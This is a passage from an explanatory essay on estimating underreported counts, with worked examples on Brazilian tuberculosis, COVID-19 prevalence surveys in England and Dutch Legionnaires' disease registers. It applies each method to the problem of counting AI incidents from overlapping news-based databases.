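Analysts can also assume that some counts are complete. *Estimativa da incidência, análise espacial e epidemiológica da tuberculose no Brasil* (da Silva, 2018) treated most microregions' counts as complete and the rest, where poverty was high and surveillance poor, as lower bounds. This gave a reporting rate of 88.4 percent for the Northeast, the region with the largest gap. If the counts assumed to be complete also missed cases, the true rate is lower.

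Covariates that affect only the amount of TB or only its reporting give more limited help. If timeliness has no effect on how much TB there is, any difference in reports between prompt and slow microregions that remains after allowing for everything else must come from reporting. This difference shows how p varies from place to place but gives little information about its overall level. Even that little depends on the log-odds formula being right, because the formula restricts how p can change as timeliness rises.

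Similarly, in AI incident databases, Atherton's search through local news in Kosovo raised the number of incidents recorded there without changing how many had occurred. The example is imperfect because he already had reason to expect incidents there. Still, a record of which countries' news the editors had searched, and when, would help anyone fitting such a model to AIID.

### When a covariate affects both sides

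Many covariates plausibly affect both the number of events and the chance that an event is reported. For example, people in richer countries probably use AI more, and those countries have more journalists to write about it when it goes wrong.

Suppose one district has few clinics and reports 200 cases, while another has many clinics and reports 800. Perhaps both have 1,000 cases, and clinics raise the reporting probability from 20 to 80 percent. Or perhaps the first has 250 cases and the second 4,000, and reporting falls from 80 to 20 percent. The second explanation is strange, but it fits equally well if the number of clinics appears in the formulas for both λ and p. For any values of λ and p, replacing p with 1 − p and λ with λp/(1 − p) leaves the expected reports and the form of both formulas unchanged. Leaving clinics out of the formula for λ rules out the second explanation.

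Putting a covariate in the wrong part of the model, incidence or reporting, is worse than not using it. Stoner and colleagues simulated 100 areas with one covariate for incidence and one for reporting. The model recovered the true counts well when each covariate was in the correct part, but when the two were swapped it did worse than a model with no covariates. They suggest leaving out any covariate if there is serious doubt about which part it belongs in.

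Treatment timeliness may affect TB incidence as well as reporting, because patients who start treatment late infect people for longer. If microregions with slow treatment had 10 percent more TB for this reason, their reporting probability would be about 61 percent of that in microregions with prompt treatment, instead of 67 percent, and the model would understate the gap in reporting.

A second kind of record can replace the assumption that a covariate affects only incidence or only reporting. *Bayesian evidence synthesis to estimate subnational TB incidence* (Chitwood, Pelissari and colleagues, 2021) added death certificates to the data from Brazil's TB register. TB treatment in Brazil is available only through the public health system, so the register is a good count of treated patients. The death certificates also include people who were never treated.

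For example, suppose a district has 900 treated patients and 100 TB deaths. If 6 percent of treated patients die, 54 of the deaths were among treated patients and 46 among untreated people. If half of untreated people with TB die, there were 92 of them, and the district treated 91 percent of its cases. If a third die, there were 138, and it treated 87 percent.

The method requires an estimate of how many people survive TB without treatment, but not a prior on reporting. The last study of untreated survival ended in 1970. Doctors also leave TB off some death certificates, and the only recent Brazilian study of how often this happens covers one city. Chitwood and colleagues surveyed experts to get plausible ranges for both quantities.

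For 2017 they estimated that Brazil treated 91.9 percent of new TB cases (95 percent interval 89.6 to 93.7), leaving 6,947 people untreated (5,348 to 9,158). In 2022 the same group (Chitwood, Alves and colleagues) published a later version, *A spatial-mechanistic model to estimate subnational tuberculosis burden with routinely collected data*, which covered 5,568 municipalities from 2016 to 2018. The death records made it possible to use poverty, prisons, hospital beds, access to primary care and income on both sides of the model. The later version also estimated deaths during treatment differently. It put the treated share at 86 percent (82 to 89), with 13,049 people untreated each year (9,941 to 17,247).

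The second estimate of untreated people is nearly double the first, and the intervals don't overlap, even though both estimates use the same register and death records. Each interval covers the uncertainty within its own model but not the chance that the model is wrong, so the full range of plausible answers may be wider than either.

### Vague priors and infinite totals

An analyst who knows nothing about the reporting probability might choose a prior that treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, but this can make the expected true count infinite. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (Bradshaw and Blei, 2024) cites a 1998 proof by the statisticians Moreno and Girón that this happens when the prior is combined with either of two standard vague priors on the rate.

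The result is easiest to see with the vague prior that gives equal weight to every tenfold range of rates, so that 1 to 10 is as likely as 10 to 100. With this prior the reports teach the analyst nothing about p, and its posterior is still uniform between 0 and 1. For any particular p, the expected true count is y/p. The overall expectation is the average of y/p over all values of p:

∫ (y / p) dp, from 0 to 1

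With 100 reports, values of p between 0.1 and 1 contribute about 230 to this average. Values between 0.01 and 0.1 contribute another 230, because they are a tenth as likely but imply totals ten times as large. The same is true of values between 0.001 and 0.01, and so on without end, so the average is infinite. The posterior is still of some use, because its median is about 200. Ruling out reporting probabilities below one in a thousand gives an average of about 690, and ruling out only those below one in a million gives about 1,380. The average then depends on a cutoff that the analyst may have picked for convenience.

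This matters for AI incidents because their reporting probabilities could plausibly be very low, as the rough figures for chatbots and self-harm in the first section suggest.

American colleges must publish how many sexual assaults students report to them each year. The total rose by nearly 50 percent from 2014 to 2018, while the number of students hardly changed. The rise could mean more assaults, which would be bad news, or more students reporting them, which would be good news. Bradshaw and Blei needed informative priors because the totals alone can't separate these two explanations.

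Bradshaw and Blei took outside information from the National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks a large sample of Americans about crimes they have suffered, including those they never reported to the police. Its estimates for people aged 18 to 24 ranged from about 1 to 10 sexual assaults per 1,000 people a year, and some of these estimates were based on very few cases. Bradshaw and Blei centred their prior on the assault rate at 4.1 per 1,000, with half the probability between 2.3 and 7.4. Their prior on the reporting rate is centred on about 22 percent but allows large differences between schools. The fitted model, which covers 1,973 schools, suggests that reporting rates rose between 2014 and 2019 and vary widely between schools.

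The survey covers the whole population, and people may tell the police things they would not tell a college, or vice versa. The priors are therefore informed guesses about campuses, but they are still much better than a prior under which the expected number of assaults has no limit.

### What weekly counts add

The TB model treats the counts as unrelated once the covariates and local effects are known. With an infectious disease, though, this week's cases help cause next week's, and the strength of that link carries some information about reporting. Slater and Bebeziqi (2025), in *Modelling Under-Reported Data*, studied a simple model of it:

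expected cases this week = ν + φ × last week's cases

Here φ is the reproduction number, if infection takes about a week to pass on, and ν is the number of cases that come from elsewhere. Analysts often fit this model to reported cases as if every case had been reported. The table applies Slater and Bebeziqi's formulas to an epidemic whose true values are φ = 0.8 and ν = 5.

| Share of cases reported | Estimated φ | Estimated ν |
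|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 80% | 0.73 | 5.3 |
| 40% | 0.52 | 4.8 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 3.4 |
| 40%, with counts divided by 0.4 | 0.52 | 12.0 |

Random gaps in reporting add noise, which weakens the correlation between one week's count and the next. The model then underestimates transmission and may attribute too many cases to outside sources. Multiplying the counts by the correct factor doesn't solve this, as the last row shows. It restores the average number of cases, but it scales the noise by the same factor, so the correlation between weeks stays as weak as before.

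According to the last section, a constant reporting probability leaves the reproduction number unchanged. This is true of expected numbers, and nearly true in a big epidemic wave, where cases rise and fall far more than they would by chance. But the estimate is seriously biased when the counts vary only a little more than they would by chance.

In this simple model, p can be estimated from the reports alone. For example, if reported cases average 10 a week, with a variance of 17.1 and a correlation of 0.52 between neighbouring weeks, then φ must be 0.8 and p must be 0.4. But this relies on the true counts varying exactly as they would under a Poisson distribution. Bracher and Held (2020), in *A marginal moment matching approach for fitting endemic-epidemic models*, let cases vary more than that and let infections have longer-lasting effects. They found that models with quite different reporting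 probabilities then fit almost identically, so p has to come from outside knowledge. Slater and Bebeziqi reply that these additions have no concrete meaning in the model, and that analysing several regions together can restore the missing information if the regions share some parameters. But disease counts usually vary more than the Poisson distribution allows, so Bracher and Held's version seems safer to rely on.

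Slater and Bebeziqi include the missing reports in the model instead of correcting the counts beforehand. Fitting such a model is slow because the true count for every week is an unknown whole number, and the fastest fitting programs can't handle whole-number unknowns. Slater and Bebeziqi therefore replace each unknown count with a normally distributed quantity that has the same mean and variance, fit the model, and then convert the results back to whole numbers. In their simulations, this approximation led to nearly the same conclusions as the exact model.

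They also criticise Stoner and colleagues for leaving out transmission, since without it the model cannot estimate p from the data. That is a fair point about infectious diseases, but it offers little help with AI incidents, because one chatbot's bad advice doesn't cause another chatbot to give bad advice. If AI incident reports cluster in time, it may well be because one news story prompts others, in which case the clustering reflects reporting rather than harm.

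### How much of the answer is the prior

For the national total, Stoner and colleagues mostly got back the reporting rate of about 88 percent that they had assumed in their prior. They accept that a different prior would probably have changed the corrected counts, and that a badly wrong one would make the counts inaccurate. In one simulation, the true reporting probability in a typical area was 50 percent and the prior was centred on 65 percent. The posterior moved towards the true value, but the simulated data followed the model's formulas exactly, which real data won't.

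The differences between places depend much less on the prior. Reporting probabilities of 60 percent in slow microregions and 90 percent in prompt ones would produce the same reports as probabilities of 40 and 60 percent with 50 percent more TB everywhere. In both cases, slow microregions report two-thirds as large a share of their cases as prompt ones, provided that timeliness affects only reporting and not the amount of TB.

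A sufficiently wide prior also gives intervals that usually contain the true count. Stoner and colleagues tested this on simulated data by varying the centre and width of the prior. The 95 percent intervals for the true counts performed well unless the prior was both narrow and centred far from the true value. With the original standard deviation of 0.4, the intervals began to miss too often when the centre was wrong by less than 0.5 on the log-odds scale, so they chose 0.6, which gives a wider range of estimates.

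The two studies that used death certificates give different estimates of how many Brazilians with TB go untreated, but both find the highest treated share in São Paulo, at 94.8 percent in one and 89 percent in the other. Both also find lower shares in the Northeast, though they differ on which state has the lowest. Their agreement isn't independent confirmation, because they share most of their data. But for a health ministry deciding where to send extra staff, the ranking of states matters more than the national percentage.

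## Random infection surveys in England and the bounds that hold without them

The estimates of TB in Brazil depended on outside knowledge, such as a prior on the share of cases reported. Researchers who lack such knowledge can still calculate which totals are compatible with the data, though the range may be very wide. A government with enough money can instead test people at random. During the COVID-19 pandemic, two economists calculated ranges for Illinois, New York and Italy, while England tested random samples of its population on a very large scale.

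Early in the pandemic, most health agencies reserved tests for people who had symptoms or had been near a confirmed case. These people were more likely than others to be infected, so the share of tests that were positive overstated how common the virus was. But the number of positive tests understated the number of infections, because many infected people were never tested. The results untested people would have had are missing not at random, since infection makes people feel ill and look for a test.

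### What test results can establish alone

Let t be the share of people who take a test, q the share of those who are infected, and u the infected share of everyone else. The prevalence, meaning the infected share of the whole population, is:

prevalence = t × q + (1 − t) × u

Suppose the test makes no mistakes, 5 percent of people take it, and 20 percent of them are positive. Prevalence could then be anywhere from 1 percent (0.05 × 0.2), if nobody else is infected, to 96 percent, if everybody else is. The range is always as wide as the untested share of the population, so testing half the country would still leave a gap of 50 percentage points.

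*Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) narrows the range by assuming that untested people are no more likely to be infected than tested people. In the example, u can then be at most 20 percent, so prevalence lies between 1 and 20 percent. The assumption is very plausible when tests go mainly to people with symptoms. It would be less plausible if employers screened healthy staff every week while people with coughs stayed at home untested.

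Economists call this approach partial identification, because the data and assumptions narrow a quantity to a range but not to a single value. Unlike a confidence interval, the range won't shrink with more data of the same kind, and values near its middle are no better supported than values near its ends.

Real tests also make mistakes. Manski and Molinari assumed that every positive result was correct, but that between 10 and 40 percent of the people who tested negative were infected anyway. The first version of their paper gives these bounds on the share of people infected at any time up to 6 April 2020:

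| | Share tested | Positive among the tested | Bounds on the share infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 0.5% | 19.5% | 0.1% to 51.7% |
| New York | 1.7% | 40.8% | 0.8% to 64.5% |
| Italy | 1.2% | 18.4% | 0.3% to 51.0% |

Without the assumption about untested people, each range would have been more than 98 points wide.

Much of the remaining width comes from the allowance for false negatives. With a perfect test, the upper limit for Illinois would be 19.5 percent. The allowance raises it to 51.7 percent because the limit for the half a percent of residents who were tested also applies to everyone else. The allowance is very generous. If 40 percent of the people with negative results in Illinois were infected, the test detected only 38 percent of the infected people who took it. If it detected at least half of them, the upper limit would fall to 39 percent. Antibody surveys later put most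 American states below 10 percent in the summer of 2020, so the true rates were probably near the bottom of these ranges.

Even wide bounds can rule out some fatality rates. By 6 April, 12.5 percent of Italy's confirmed patients had died. At least 0.3 percent of Italians had been infected, which is more than the confirmed cases alone, so Manski and Molinari calculated that at most 8.6 percent of infected people had died by that date. This assumes the official death count is correct, which they warn it may not be.

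Narrower ranges require stronger assumptions. *Estimating population infection rates from non-random testing data* reports much narrower intervals for American states, but only by assuming a specific model of how people are selected for testing. According to the paper, the intervals would be wider if they allowed for the chance that this model is wrong.

Applying such bounds to AI incidents would require knowing how many cases were examined and found harmless. Health agencies publish their negative tests, but news-based incident databases have no equivalent, because journalists rarely write about chatbot conversations in which nothing went wrong. Without that number, the recorded incidents give a lower limit on the total but no upper limit.

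### Two surveys of England

Two large surveys in England tested people for coronavirus whether or not they felt ill. Imperial College London led REACT-1 (Real-time Assessment of Community Transmission), and the Office for National Statistics (ONS) ran the Coronavirus Infection Survey.

REACT-1 drew names from the National Health Service's list of everyone registered with a family doctor in England. Atchison, Gilby and colleagues (2025) report in *Strategies to Increase Response Rate and Reduce Nonresponse Bias* that the study sent out 14.0 million invitations over 19 rounds between May 2020 and March 2022. People aged five and over who agreed to take part received a kit by post, swabbed their own nose and throat, and sent the swab to a laboratory. The study obtained 2.5 million valid results, a response rate of 17.9 percent. The rate fell from 30.5 percent in the first round, during lockdown,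 to 11.7 percent by the summer of 2021.

The ONS survey began with households that had taken part in earlier ONS surveys. It soon ran out of these and switched to AddressBase, a national list of addresses. *External review by Patrick Sturgis* reports that 177,923 of the 1,400,783 households invited at that stage signed up, or about 13 percent. By the end of January 2022, ONS had enrolled about 490,000 people in England. Imperial College London's *Learning from the pandemic in real-time* explains that REACT-1 tested different people in each round, while ONS sent trained staff to test the same households repeatedly.

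The ONS survey covered only private households, so it missed care homes and student halls. From October 2020 it was meant to test 150,000 people in England every two weeks. *An analysis of 45 large-scale wastewater sites in England* gives an expected margin of error for each of the nine English regions of about 0.2 percentage points either way when prevalence was 0.5 percent. When prevalence was 0.1 percent, the expected margin was about 0.1 points, as large as the prevalence itself.

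The ONS survey, which covered the whole United Kingdom and ran until 2023, had a direct cost of £988.5 million, according to ONS's reply to a freedom of information request. An ONS-commissioned evaluation reported more than 8.4 million swab tests by March 2022, so the cost per swab was at most about £118. The cost includes 2.1 million blood tests and participants' vouchers, worth £50 for the first visit and £25 for each later one. REACT-1 was probably much cheaper, since it needed no home visits. A notice on Contracts Finder (2020), the government's contracts website, lists £1.4 million for REACT-1's first cycle and parts of a related antibody study, but the later rounds must have spent more than that on postage alone.

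In REACT-1's first round, 159 of about 120,600 swabs (0.13 percent) were positive. *Twin peaks* reports that by March 2022 prevalence had reached its highest level in the study so far, just as England lifted its last legal restrictions.

*Improving local prevalence estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infections using a causal debiasing framework* (Nicholson, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021) compares REACT-1's results with official results from hospitals and public test sites. The share of official tests that were positive was clearly higher than the survey's estimate of prevalence, while official cases as a share of the whole population were too low.

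### Correcting local tests with a national survey

The first round of REACT-1 tested 120,000 people and found 159 positive swabs, about one for every two of England's 316 local authority districts, so it gave little information about any one district. The official testing programme had far more local data, but they were biased. Nicholson and colleagues used the survey to measure this bias across a whole region, then corrected each district's test results for it.

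They defined the bias as

δ = log [odds of being tested if infected / odds of being tested if not infected]

A δ of 0 means that infected people are no more likely than others to take a test. A δ of 3 means that their odds of taking one are about 20 times as high.

In a hypothetical region of 5 million people, the survey finds that 1 percent, or 50,000, are infected. Official test sites record 14,500 positive results and 99,000 negative ones. If nobody takes two tests and the tests are always accurate, 29 percent of infected people took a test (14,500 of 50,000), as did 2 percent of uninfected people (99,000 of 4.95 million). The odds of having taken a test are 0.41 for infected people and 0.020 for uninfected people, a ratio of 20, so δ is 3. The share of official tests that are positive, nearly 13 percent, is about 13 times the true prevalence, while recorded cases amount to 0.29 percent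 of the population, less than a third of the true prevalence.

One district in this region has 100,000 people, 764 positive tests and 2,940 negative ones. About 3 percent of uninfected people there took a test, more than in the region as a whole. At 20 times those odds, about 38 percent of infected people took one. The 764 positive tests therefore represent about 2,000 infections (764 / 0.38), a prevalence of 2 percent. That is twice the region's prevalence, after accounting for the district's higher testing rate.

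This assumes the district has the same δ as its region. If the district's ratio of odds were 10 instead of 20, the same test results would imply about 3,200 infections.

Nicholson and colleagues estimated δ for each of the nine regions, using official tests from 31 May 2020 to 20 June 2021. They assumed that δ changes smoothly in the weeks between survey rounds. They carried the uncertainty about δ through to the district estimates, so the intervals are wider when the survey gives less information about the bias. The method can also allow for test errors if their rates are known.

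To check the results, they compared the corrected district estimates with REACT-1's own figures for the same districts, which had gone into the model only as regional totals. In five survey rounds between November 2020 and May 2021, the average error ranged from −0.08 to 0.03 percentage points. These small averages are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem, because δ was estimated from the regional totals of those same rounds, so errors in individual districts would tend to cancel out.

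In a harder test, the researchers left out the January 2021 round and estimated δ for that month from the rounds before and after. The intervals became wider, but the average error was still only 0.05 points. Estimates also stayed accurate with a single national δ for each week, which suggests that a survey too small to give regional figures could still be useful.

The corrected test data consistently gave narrower intervals than the REACT-1 survey, though these intervals are correct only if δ is correct. In the three rounds from November 2020 to February 2021, REACT-1 had between 248 and 2,387 swabs per district, while the official programme had between 1,117 and 42,458 tests. A survey that finds 5 positives in 500 swabs shows only that prevalence is probably between 0.3 and 2.3 percent.

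### People who ignored the invitation

Inviting people at random doesn't produce a random sample if most of them never reply. Without assumptions about the people who didn't reply, the bounds for REACT-1 are nearly as wide as those for ordinary testing. If 17.9 percent of invited people respond and 1 percent of those respondents are infected, prevalence among everyone invited could be anywhere from 0.2 to 82 percent.

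The survey is still far more informative than that, because infection probably affects the decision to post a swab much less than the decision to seek a test. If infected people were four-fifths as likely as others to respond, a true prevalence of 1 percent would appear as 0.8 percent, whereas the official tests in the earlier example gave 13 percent. But this is a judgement about why people respond, and the swab results can't confirm it.

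Young people, men, ethnic minorities and people in poor areas responded to REACT-1 less often than others, so the researchers gave more weight to those who did respond. Weighting works if the responders in each group resemble the rest of the group, so that the data are missing at random. This assumption is harder to rely on when few people respond. In the autumn of 2021, only 3.4 percent of invited people aged 18 to 22 who were offered no payment returned a swab, so each responder represented about 29 people. Atchison and colleagues think REACT-1 probably underestimated prevalence even after weighting, because the people it missed were less often vaccinated and more often infected.

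Money helped more than persuasion. In a randomised experiment that autumn, a £10 voucher raised the response among people aged 18 to 22 from 3.4 to 8.1 percent, £20 raised it to 11.9 percent, and £30 to 18.2 percent. Rewording the letters made little difference, and an extra text message raised the share of registered people who returned their swab only from 70.2 to 73.3 percent. (An AI company that samples its own conversation logs at random largely avoids this problem, since it already holds the conversations.)

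Any bias in the survey carries over into the corrected estimates from local tests. If REACT-1 had found 0.8 percent in the example region instead of 1 percent, the estimate for the district would also have been nearly a fifth too low. Comparing the district estimates with REACT-1 couldn't reveal this, because both would be wrong in the same direction.

### Reported cases as a lower limit

Most countries never had a random survey like England's, and many have since stopped counting cases carefully. Peng, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Modeling of Two Stochastic Processes, with Application to Learning Hospitalization Dynamics*, propose a model for such places. The model estimates infections in Ottawa, Canada, from the amount of virus in sewage, daily hospital admissions, and reported cases.

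In the model, infection drives the first two signals. Each infected person sheds a random amount of virus into the sewage and has some daily chance of going to hospital. The number of infected people rises and falls in smooth waves, with separate waves for Omicron and for earlier variants.

Peng and colleagues' model uses the number of reported active cases only as a lower limit. It calculates the probability that the number of infected people is at least that high, whereas an ordinary model calculates the probability that the two numbers are equal.

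Under the new rule, reported cases can raise the prevalence estimate but never lower it. For example, a prevalence of 1 percent in a city of 100,000 people implies about 1,000 infected people, give or take 60. If the city reports 300 cases, an ordinary model rules out 1 percent as far too high. Under the new rule, 300 reported cases are no evidence against 1 percent, because at that prevalence at least 300 people would almost certainly be infected. If the city reports 1,200 cases, both models rule out 1 percent as too low.

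Peng and colleagues tested the method on simulated epidemics. In the worst scenario, reports were complete on a fifth of days and covered only a fifth of infections on the rest. For one variant, the true hospital admission rate was 2.0 per 1,000 infected people per day. The ordinary method, which treats reports as complete, estimated 6.0, and the new method estimated 2.2. The new method had less advantage when reporting was nearly complete. For the other variant, with a true rate of 5.0, the ordinary method gave an average estimate of 5.4 and the new one 4.6, though the new method's estimates varied much less between simulations. Every scenario had complete reports on at least a fifth of days, and those days help to set the overall level of the estimates.

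Nobody knows on which days reports were complete in Ottawa, so the researchers fitted the model under three assumptions: that reports were always complete, that they were complete only while testing was widely available, and that they were never complete. The timing and shape of the waves hardly changed, and Omicron infections led to hospital admission less often than earlier ones in all three versions. The level did change, with estimated admission rates for the Delta period of 3.1, 3.2 and 1.9 per 1,000 infected people per day, respectively.

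Sewage and hospital data can't determine the total number of infections, because twice as many infections would produce the same data if each shed half as much virus and was half as likely to lead to hospital. The lower limit excludes only totals below the reported number. Peng and colleagues also had to fix the average length of an infection at about 14 days, and their estimate of the total depends largely on this choice. They conclude that finding the true number would require outside information, such as an antibody survey.

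An AI incident database's yearly count could enter a model in the same way, as a lower limit on the number of incidents, once editors have removed duplicates and entries that aren't incidents. But a lower limit alone reveals little about how the true number changes over time. In Ottawa, the estimated shape of the waves came mainly from sewage and hospital admissions, which kept tracking infections after testing was cut back. A model of AI incidents would also need a signal that rises and falls with harm, regardless of how many journalists are writing about it.

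## Legionnaires' disease in the Netherlands and the overlap between AI incident databases

A random survey like England's would be of little use for a rare disease. Legionnaires' disease, a severe form of pneumonia, affects roughly three in every 100,000 people in the Netherlands each year, so a survey that followed 120,000 people for a year would find three or four cases. Epidemiologists can instead compare several incomplete lists of patients and use the overlap to estimate how many patients are on none of them. They call this capture-recapture because it resembles how biologists count fish. The biologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and see how many marked fish are in the next catch.

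AI incidents also appear on several incomplete lists, but the method is less suitable for them because the three main databases all rely heavily on news reports and so tend to miss the same incidents.

### Two lists

*Legionnaires’ disease*, a study of the Belgian region of Wallonia in 2012, gives a small example. Health inspectors had received notifications of 29 cases, hospital laboratories knew of 40, and 26 cases were on both lists. So 65 percent of the laboratories' cases (26 of 40) had also reached the inspectors. If the inspectors heard about 65 percent of all other cases too, their 29 cases were 65 percent of the total, which makes the total about 45. As a formula:

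estimated total = cases on list A × cases on list B / cases on both

The study used a version with a small correction for short lists, which also gives 45. That is two more than the 43 different patients on the lists. The 95 percent interval runs from 41 to 48, although a total below 43 is impossible.

The formula depends on four assumptions:

- The population is closed, meaning that the same cases could have appeared on both lists.
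- Matching is perfect, so the analyst recognises every case that is on both lists and never mistakes two cases for one.
- The lists are independent, so being on one doesn't change a case's chance of being on the other.
- On at least one list, every case has the same chance of appearing.

The last assumption places no limit on how selective the other list can be. If laboratories catch 40 percent of both mild and severe cases, they will also catch about 40 percent of the cases on a list that contains only severe ones, so the overlap still shows the laboratories' true coverage.

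If both lists are more likely to include severe cases, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. The same happens if one list takes cases from the other. Suppose list B contains 20 percent of all cases but 40 percent of those on list A. The formula then uses 40 percent as B's coverage of all cases and gives half the true total. Missed matches between the lists shrink the overlap and raise the estimate.

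### Three Dutch registers

*Incidence and completeness of notification of Legionnaires' disease in The Netherlands* (Van Hest, Hoebe and colleagues, 2007) used three lists of patients from 2000 and 2001. Doctors had notified the authorities of 373 patients, laboratories had reported 261 with a positive test, and the national hospital register listed 663. The records had no common patient number, so the researchers matched them by hand, using details such as date of birth, sex, town and dates of illness, and found 780 different patients.

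| Lists on which patients appeared | Patients |
|---|---|
| Notification only | 56 |
| Laboratory only | 30 |
| Hospital only | 332 |
| Notification and laboratory | 31 |
| Notification and hospital | 131 |
| Laboratory and hospital | 45 |
| All three | 155 |
| None | unknown |

The figure of 332 patients known only from hospital records is partly a guess. Dutch hospitals had no specific code for Legionnaires' disease and filed it under pneumonia from "other specified bacteria". The researchers found 452 otherwise unknown patients with that code and subtracted 120 who probably had pneumonia from *E. coli*. They calculated the 120 by assuming 60,000 intensive-care admissions a year and one such pneumonia per 1,000 admissions.

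The two-list formula estimates about 865 patients from notification and hospital records, and the same from laboratory and hospital records. From notification and laboratory records it estimates 523, which can't be right, since the three lists already contained 780 patients. The notification and laboratory lists weren't independent, because notification required a laboratory diagnosis and many laboratories voluntarily sent positive results to the public health services. As a result, 71 percent of patients on the laboratory list had been notified, compared with at most 48 percent of all patients.

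With only those two lists, nobody would have known that 523 was too low. The hospital register exposed the error.

### Seven counts and an eighth that nobody has

A third list also lets analysts model the links between lists, usually with a log-linear model. This predicts the number of patients in each of the table's eight groups from the size of each list and the strength of the links between pairs of lists. Analysts fit the model to the seven known groups and then use it to predict the eighth.

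<br>

When the model includes links between all three pairs of lists, it has seven parameters for seven counts, so it always fits perfectly. To predict the eighth group, it assumes that the link between notification and laboratory records is equally strong for patients on and off the hospital list. Among patients on the hospital list, the odds of notification were 8.7 times as high for those with a laboratory record as for those without one:

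(155 / 45) / (131 / 332) = 8.7

Among patients not on the hospital list, the same ratio is (31 / 30) / (56 / x), where x is the number of patients on no list. If x is 473, the ratio is 8.7 and the total is 1,253 patients.

No data in the three registers can test this assumption. If the link were half as strong off the hospital list, x would be about 237 and the total 1,017. If it were twice as strong, x would be 946 and the total 1,726. All three versions reproduce the seven known counts exactly and differ only in the unobserved eighth. Simpler models leave out some of the links, and the data can rule out those that fit badly. But when two models both fit well, the known counts give no reason to prefer either model's prediction for the missing group.

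Van Hest and colleagues also analysed four regions separately. In three of them, the model that scored best on a rule that rewards fit and penalises complexity had a single link, between notification and laboratory records. It gave totals only slightly above the number of known patients. In the East, the model with all three links scored best, and it estimated 650 patients (95 percent interval 283 to 2,382) where the lists contained 185. The single-link model would have given about 204 there. The East's large estimate depends heavily on the only three patients there who were on the notification and laboratory lists but not the hospital list.

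To avoid such unstable results, the researchers fitted one model to all the regions together. They let each list's coverage vary by region but assumed that the links between lists were the same everywhere. This gave an estimate of 932 patients. The model still fitted badly for patients in the East who appeared only on the laboratory list, so the researchers added a parameter for that group, and the estimate fell to 886.

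| Method | Estimated patients | 95% interval | Share notified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification and laboratory lists | 523 | | 71% |
| Notification and hospital lists | 865 | | 43% |
| Laboratory and hospital lists | 865 | | 43% |
| Three lists, all pairs linked | 1,253 | 1,019 to 1,715 | 30% |
| Three lists, with regions | 932 | 851 to 1,106 | 40% |
| The same, with one extra parameter | 886 | 827 to 1,022 | 42% |

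They chose 886, partly because it is close to the two estimates of 865. This agreement is only mild support because all three figures come from the same records. The estimate also depends on the hospital codes. It drops to 727 with twice as many *E. coli* cases among the hospital patients and rises to 966 with half as many. Van Hest, Smit and colleagues (2007), in *Completeness of notification of tuberculosis in The Netherlands*, likewise warn that imperfect matching, false cases and links among all three lists can affect the result.

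Outside evidence doesn't settle the question either. The Dutch Health Council had estimated 800 cases a year, or 1,600 over the two years, by assuming that *Legionella* causes 5 percent of pneumonias that need hospital care. This total is well above 886 but inside the interval around 1,253. But Dutch studies of hospital patients with pneumonia caught outside hospital put the share at 2 to 8 percent, which on the Council's other figures would mean 640 to 2,560 cases over the two years. If the correction for *E. coli* is about right, it seems fairly safe to conclude that doctors failed to notify more than half of patients, since 780 patients were on the lists and only 373 had been notified. Whether the missing share was 58 or 70 percent is much less certain.

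### Counting only what is newsworthy

Suppose that 10,000 AI incidents happen in a year and 3,000 of them are newsworthy. One database records 1,200 of the newsworthy incidents, another independently records 1,500, and 600 are in both. The formula gives:

1,200 × 1,500 / 600 = 3,000

The estimate is correct for the newsworthy incidents but leaves out the other 7,000. It would have been the same if there had been 70,000 incidents that no journalist would cover, because the two lists and their overlap would not have changed.

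The formula may undercount even the newsworthy incidents, because some stories are much bigger than others. Suppose 1,000 of the 3,000 are big stories and the other 2,000 are small ones. The first database catches 80 percent of the big stories and 20 percent of the small ones, and the second catches 90 percent and 30 percent. The databases still contain 1,200 and 1,500 incidents, but 840 are now in both, so the estimate falls to about 2,140.

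An estimate that is too low can be useful as a lower limit. In the original example, the databases together contain 2,100 different incidents, so 3,000 is a better lower limit than a simple count. But this only works if the analyst finds nearly all the matches. If the analyst misses a fifth of the 600 matches, the estimate rises to 3,750, which is more than the number of newsworthy incidents. With worse matching, the estimate could exceed the true total of 10,000.

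### How much the real databases overlap

Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate of the number of AI incidents. The overlap figures such an estimate would need are also hard to find.

In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) studied how organisations respond to incidents. They pooled 9,705 entries: 1,200 from AIID, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from AIM. They left in duplicates between databases, so the entries describe fewer than 9,705 incidents, but the total doesn't show how many fewer.

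Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, did merge the duplicates, and found 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. Of these, 2,872 came from AIID and AIAAIC combined. The other 6,129, about two-thirds, came from AIM alone.

The combined figure of 2,872 isn't enough to work out how many incidents AIID and AIAAIC share without knowing how many each contributed. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) reports that AIID held 1,597 records of all dates in July 2026, so it might have contributed about 1,500. If AIAAIC contributed 1,700, the overlap would be 328 and the two-list formula would give about 7,800 incidents. If AIAAIC contributed 2,000, the overlap would be 628 and the formula would give about 4,800, which is 3,000 fewer.

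Even an exact count of the overlap would be hard to interpret, because the lists aren't independent. The databases rely on the same news, and some take entries directly from one another. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the 657 incidents that AIID held in May 2024.

Different definitions have the opposite effect, because incidents that only one database would ever accept make the overlap too small and the estimate too high. AIAAIC accepts controversies, and Agarwal and Nene's examples include OpenAI collecting YouTube videos to train a model and scientific journals publishing papers with AI-written introductions. A database that requires harm or near harm might reject both. An analyst could compare only events that meet both databases' definitions, but would have to judge every entry against them.

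### Matching the entries

Dutch researchers could compare dates of birth to match records, but AI incidents have no equivalent. Agarwal and Nene found only six data fields common to AIID and AIAAIC, including the title, description, date and the companies involved. Another is each database's own identification number, which doesn't help with matching unless one database cites the other's.

Allmendinger and colleagues started with records that cited the same article or the same AIID number. They then grouped records with similar wording and dates within 45 days of each other, and used a language model to identify those that described the same incident. They instructed the model to keep records separate when a match was uncertain, because a duplicate does less harm than losing an incident through a wrong merge. This rule is sensible for building a list but risky for capture-recapture, where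 every missed match inflates the estimate.

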